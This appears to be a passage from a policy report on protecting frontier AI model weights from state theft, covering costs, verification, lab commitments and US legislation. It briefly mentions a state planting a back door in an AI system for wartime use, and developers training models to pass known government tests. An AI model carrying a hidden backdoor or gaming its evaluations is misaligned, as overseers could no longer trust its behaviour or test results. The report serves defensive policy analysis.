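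The first improvements are usually the best value, which the overall comparison doesn't show. In the next table, each row adds to the protection in the row above. The chances of theft are invented for illustration, because there is too little public information to estimate them. The last column shows how much a theft would have to cost before the extra protection was worth buying.

| Step | Yearly chance of theft | Extra yearly cost | Theft must cost at least |
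|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection to low | 20% → 12% | $0.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Low to middle | 12% → 5% | $1.5 billion | $21 billion |
| Middle to high | 5% → 2% | $3.5 billion | $118 billion |

A lab that expects to lose $10 billion would pay for only the first step. The last step would be worth buying only if the expected loss were far larger, so it suits a model that could do extraordinary harm but not every model the lab has.

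Even $10 billion may be more than a lab would lose. RSA's parent company set aside only about $66 million after the 2011 theft, and QinetiQ kept winning government contracts. If a lab expected to lose only $1 billion, cutting the annual risk from 20 to 5 percent would be worth $150 million a year, less than a third of the low budget.

On the other hand, the calculation counts only the benefit of preventing state espionage. The same measures also help against criminals seeking ransom, competitors trying to steal research, and saboteurs. A lab that already needs some of these measures for other reasons should count only the cost of the rest as spending against state espionage.

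### Who bears the loss

If a dangerous model were stolen or tampered with, people outside the lab would suffer much of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in an AI system and waits until wartime to use it. The back door doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

Suppose the same theft that costs the lab $10 billion also costs everyone else $30 billion. Moving from the low to the middle level of protection would then save society $2.8 billion a year for an extra cost of $1.5 billion. The lab would receive only $0.7 billion of that benefit, so it would not pay for the move, even though it is clearly worthwhile for society. Moving from the middle to the high level would still not be worthwhile, because it would save $1.2 billion and cost $3.5 billion.

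The public sometimes loses no more than the lab does when a model is stolen. If a foreign competitor uses the stolen model to offer a cheaper chatbot, the lab loses sales but its former customers save money. Those savings offset part of the lab's loss, and taxpayers have little reason to pay to prevent that part. The case for public money is much stronger for a model that can help build weapons or break into networks than for one whose main value is commercial.

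### Who should pay

The government could require every lab with a dangerous model to reach a certain level of security at its own expense, so a gap between private and public loss does not by itself mean that the government should pay. The labs would pass part of the cost on to customers, and no lab covered by the rule would fall behind the others for obeying it. Making the labs pay is fair, since they profit from the models that create the risk. But a national rule does not bind foreign competitors, and labs can't buy hardware that nobody has developed yet.

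In the example, the first step already pays for itself, so a subsidy for it would mostly replace money the lab ought to spend anyway. A lab might also delay security work in the hope of a grant. Public control doesn't guarantee safety either. IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

Public money makes the most sense for things that many labs need but none can profitably develop alone. If one lab paid to develop a tamper-resistant chip, the chipmaker could then sell it to that lab's competitors. IAPS recommends government research programs on such hardware, and Nevo also wants government agencies to share intelligence and test labs' defenses with methods that private testers cannot use. Chip research and small prototype data centers would cost far less than full-scale facilities and would indicate how much those facilities are likely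 to cost.

Governments can also pay as customers. IAPS suggests that they require labs to meet a security standard to win contracts. Defense contractors can already recover many security costs through the prices they charge the Pentagon. A lab could do the same for a model it runs for the government in a protected facility, while covering the cost of protecting its ordinary business itself.

For the most sensitive uses, Nevo proposes data centers that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Taxpayers would pay for security the government had decided it needed, and they would own the buildings afterward.

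## Checking a lab's security and deciding who answers for it

A state that steals a model will try to keep the theft secret, so whoever pays for a lab's security can't judge it by waiting for a theft. Outsiders can read the lab's documents, ask for a certificate, hire people to break in, search for intruders already inside, or rely on the lab to disclose incidents. Any of these checks can show that a lab falls short of a security level, but none can prove that it has reached SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to stop states.

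### Documents and certificates

Reading a lab's documents is the easiest check and can quickly show that the lab is not at SL4. A lab falls short if it has never decided which attackers it wants to stop, or if it lets any manager grant exceptions. Good documents are much weaker evidence that a lab is secure, as defense contractors' inflated scores showed. A reviewer learns more from records that staff produce in their normal work, such as the list of approved copies of the weights and the log of emergency overrides.

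A certificate means that at least one outsider has seen some of the evidence. AI companies commonly hold commercial certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2, an auditor examines the protections a company describes and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over several months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security risks, within a scope the company chooses. Both exist mainly to reassure business customers about their data. A lab could hold both and still keep a training checkpoint on a poorly protected server that no auditor was asked to examine.

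No accredited scheme appears to exist for certifying a lab against RAND's levels, and the SL5 standard is still a draft. A future scheme should not let labs hire their own assessors, the way CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for contractors, lets companies hire theirs. Its certificates should also expire sooner than CMMC's, which last three years, long enough for a lab to replace most of its computers.

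### Red teams

A red team tests the defenses directly, but with far fewer resources than a state. RAND describes a standard state operation as 100 people working for a year, or 1,200 person-months. Five testers working for a month put in less than half a percent of that effort. The lab can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start, such as an ordinary researcher's account or access to the isolated network. It can also plant a file of random data as large as the weights and ask them to get it out.

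If the testers fail in ten attempts, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5 percent. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and as good as a state's. A success is much more informative, because a state could do whatever five people did in a month.

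Testers also have to obey the law. With the lab's permission, they can send deceptive emails and try doors, but they can't threaten a researcher's parents or tamper with chips at a factory. So a lab that has passed every test may still be exposed to methods that states use but criminals rarely do.

### Searching for intruders and disclosing incidents

Specialists can also search the lab's logs, computers and network traffic for intruders who are already there. A clean result is less reassuring if the intruder is good at hiding. For example, if the chance that someone is inside is 20 percent before the search, and the search would find 60 percent of such intruders, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9 percent. If the search would find only 20 percent, as might be true for a leading intelligence service, the chance falls only to about 17 percent. In 2010, QinetiQ's investigators got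 a clean result while intruders were still inside.

Intelligence agencies can improve a lab's odds of finding intruders, since they may know which tools and internet addresses a foreign intelligence service is using. A lab should ask for their help before it suspects a breach, and repeat the search at irregular intervals.

Disclosure reveals only what a lab has noticed and chosen, or been forced, to report. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report some safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A lab would probably not have to report that a foreign service had quietly copied its model. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models is stricter. Companies that sign it agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, though those reports are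 not necessarily public.

A reviewer who can't run every check can still look for signs of trouble.

| Check | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Documents | The lab names no attacker, or weakens a promise between versions without explaining why |
| Certificate | The assessment leaves out research computers, backups or the network used to manage machines |
| Red team | The security team chose the targets and knew the dates, or old findings remain unfixed |
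| Search for intruders | Logs go back only weeks, or the search software runs on only some machines |
| Disclosure | The lab announces "no evidence" of theft without describing what investigators examined |

### What the labs promise

The five best-known US developers have all published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will handle dangerous models. Their promises about securing model weights differ widely. The table gives the date of each promise because labs often revise the frameworks.

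| Lab | Promise | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The ASL-3 security standard, which the company has applied since May 2025 | Criminals, corporate spies, most insiders and untargeted state hacking. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, and sophisticated insiders. |
| OpenAI | Stronger security for models rated "High" or "Critical" (April 2025) | No defined class of attacker or RAND level |
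| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that help with weapons or hacking, SL3 or SL4 for those that greatly speed up AI research (September 2025) | Up to standard operations by leading cyber powers, but only for models that could automate AI research |
| Meta | Access for a few experts, and protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable (February 2025) | None named |
| xAI | Security sufficient to protect critical model information (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" |

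None of these promises covers a top-priority operation by a leading state. Anthropic states its exclusions clearly, so customers and officials can see which risk remains. OpenAI's wording is more open to dispute. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to stop developing any model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls. It has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", so outsiders need to know what those controls are and who has tested them.

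*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so known methods could close much of the gap.

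These scores cover all catastrophic risks, not only theft, and they measure promises instead of practice, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't mean that a third of its security is in place. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that they broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear reason.

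### What the public evidence shows

Anthropic has published the most about protecting weights. When it adopted its current standard in 2025, it described more than 100 security measures, including two-person authorization and early limits on outgoing data. These are the right kinds of measures for SL3, but the company itself supplied the description. Google has the longest technical record, including published work on BeyondCorp and on detecting insiders. That record mostly concerns its corporate network, and the defenses it describes did not stop Linwei Ding.

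Public information about security at OpenAI and Meta mostly concerns their offices and research files, so it shows little about the servers that hold their weights. KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had posted online a key to some of the company's private models. A security company alerted the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. The key let people use the models but not obtain the weights, so the slow response is a more serious warning sign than the leak itself.

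No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed that any of these labs has reached SL3, let alone SL4. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most of them were between SL2 and SL3, which is still one of the few estimates by someone who works closely with them. They may have improved a good deal since then, but a customer or government should treat SL4 as unproven at all five until outside testers have tried to steal something from them.

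### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main reasons were to make the weights more secure and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision.

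Anthropic was in effect admitting that its security was not yet good enough for its next model. The admission is credible because it was expensive. If a release is worth $115 million a week, as in the earlier cost example, a six-week delay cost about $690 million. The company also did what a cautious lab should by finishing the protection before creating the model.

But the passage gives no security level, list of attackers or set of measures, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether Anthropic has met its new standard or just decided to stop waiting. The delay also doesn't protect the models Anthropic already has. Six weeks is long enough to delete stray copies, narrow access and test limits on outgoing data, but not to build a shielded facility or design a chip.

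In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement, because making very advanced AI safe could take many years. Any slowdown depends on security, because one theft could erase the US lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the lab that had slowed down would bear the loss.

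Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. These evaluators are outside experts who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If their job included security, they could see exceptions and shortcuts that a visiting auditor would miss. But they would also be new insiders, so the lab would have to screen them and prevent them from copying the weights.

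### What the defense authorization acts require

The most specific US rule so far on protecting model weights is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defense policy law. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and put it into suppliers' contracts. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls this "an important first".

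The framework must cover weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build a system, including assets that the older contractor rules can miss. It must also address insider threats, tampering and supply-chain risks. The strictest requirements should give the most capable systems protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The Pentagon must weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

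The rule covers only systems the Pentagon acquires. It probably wouldn't cover a lab's unreleased model, which is often the one a spy wants most. Congress also told the Pentagon to build the framework on CMMC where feasible, but the Pentagon suspended most of CMMC in July 2026. Section 1513 required a progress report to Congress by mid-June but sets no deadline for the framework.

Section 6601 of the act is broader but weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency must write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states. Lawfare adds that the agency's AI Security Center is responsible for this work. Labs can ignore the guidance, but an insurer, customer or court could later ask why they did.

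The act for fiscal year 2027 was still not law in early December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and also includes a plan for deploying AI models faster.

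One US Senate bill defines a reportable incident to include theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them. Unlike California's law, it would count these incidents as reportable even if no one was hurt. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

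### What the agencies offer

Labs can get practical help as well as guidance. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, help vet staff, strengthen data centers and provide technical support similar to what defense contractors receive. They may also join research that companies cannot do alone.

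A lab most needs these things from a government, because no private firm can read a foreign service's communications or check a job applicant against classified records. But the memorandum makes them optional for the lab and lists them as things the partnerships "may" include. It sets no budget and doesn't specify how many labs the government will help. Agencies' own security is also imperfect. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

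A separate executive order from June set up tests of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The tests help the government judge what a thief would gain by stealing a model, but they don't measure how well the lab is protected against theft.

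In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated task is to coordinate the government's efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It is also meant to protect Americans' interests.

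That announcement gives the force no specific duty to protect labs from spies. Its leader has authority over the intelligence agencies, so the force could speed up the help they offer labs, but it could equally focus on adoption and industry relations. A lab should ask which official will take its call during a suspected theft, because a coordinating body may not have its own investigators.

### Who could be responsible

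In Stassis (2026), *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, says companies are responsible for safeguarding their models. Companies certainly have to do most of the daily work. Whether they alone should decide how much security is enough is a separate question, and there are several alternatives.

| Who sets the standard | Models covered | Who checks | Main gap |
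|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab | Those the lab chooses | The lab and people it hires | Others suffer much of the harm from a theft |
| The Pentagon, by contract | Systems the Pentagon buys | Officials or approved assessors | Unreleased models, and labs without contracts |
| A regulator, by law | All models above a set threshold | The regulator or accredited testers | Slow rules, and no authority over foreign labs |
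| The government, at its own sites | A few of the most dangerous | The agencies that run the sites | The government inspects itself |

Letting labs decide gives the decision to the people who know their systems best, but it puts a lab that spends more on security than its rivals at a disadvantage. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy reflects this problem by separating what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. California's law fines a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, but a framework that makes vague promises is hard to violate. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of the lowest security budget estimated earlier.

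Setting security requirements through contracts is quicker than passing a new law, since the Pentagon can write terms into its next purchase. But the threat to cancel a contract is weaker if the military depends on the model, and the June memorandum lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year, even to companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end.

### The case for treating labs as defense contractors

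Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that only a government can protect AI secrets against a determined foreign state. A company cannot see most of the threat, investigate a spy abroad, or compel a foreign power to stop. The United States already has a system for private firms that hold secrets this important.

The argument for treating labs like defense contractors is strong for the most dangerous models, but it depends on which contractor rules would apply. The rules for classified work have a better public record than those for unclassified networks. Adding labs to CMMC, which covers unclassified networks, would only give them paperwork designed for defending against weaker attackers. Applying the full classified system to every researcher would exclude most foreign staff and slow everyone else, so it makes sense only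 for a small part of a lab.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would help officials identify the labs whose models greatly speed up their research. Those labs have the most to lose to state espionage, and officials cannot reliably identify them from their public products.

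### The case against handing control to security agencies

A government that protects a lab can also put pressure on it. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its models. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covered the possible use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. In June the government abruptly ordered that foreign nationals be barred from two Anthropic models. A lab that relies on the same government for staff vetting and secure buildings would find it harder to refuse a demand it thought wrong.

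Secrecy is the second worry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models and to give the details only to participating companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of tests would help attackers and developers could train models to pass them. But it also leaves smaller labs unsure what the framework contains. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays critics' concern that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Large companies that help write private rules can also shape them to suit themselves.

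Representative Lori Trahan argues in Nolan's report that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a civilian-led federal framework for frontier AI. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that a colleague of Trahan's was still pressing in late August for a committee vote and new language on containing AI systems. The administration has preferred cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised that approach in September.

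Others fear that one government project would give too much power to whoever controls it. The research group Forethought argued this in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). It was also unsure whether merging the labs would improve security, because a single project might be better guarded but would attract more spying. Several labs with separate systems give thieves more targets, but they also make it harder for one official or executive to use the most powerful AI without anyone else being able to object.

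### Dividing the job

Nuclear power offers a partial model. Private companies own most US reactors and pay for their guards, who must be able to stop a defined set of attackers. Federal rules don't require the companies to defend a plant against an enemy state, since that is the government's job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly sends mock attackers to test the guards. It keeps the details secret but publishes a yearly summary of the results.

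AI labs need a different dividing line, because foreign states spy on companies every day but rarely attack power plants. A binding standard could make every frontier developer responsible for SL3, and for SL4 once its model has dangerous abilities that no freely available model has. The government would supply intelligence, vetting and tests beyond what a company can manage, and would share responsibility for SL5. Section 1513 could add stricter terms for the systems the Pentagon buys.

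A civilian regulator could run the scheme while cleared specialists from the intelligence agencies did the hardest tests. The regulator would publish the standard, the date of each lab's last test and whether the lab passed, and give the technical findings only to the lab and a few cleared overseers, including members of Congress. A lab that failed would get a short deadline to fix the problem before the regulator published the result. The law would also have to name the official who can order a lab to delay training, and give the lab a quick way to challenge that order in court.
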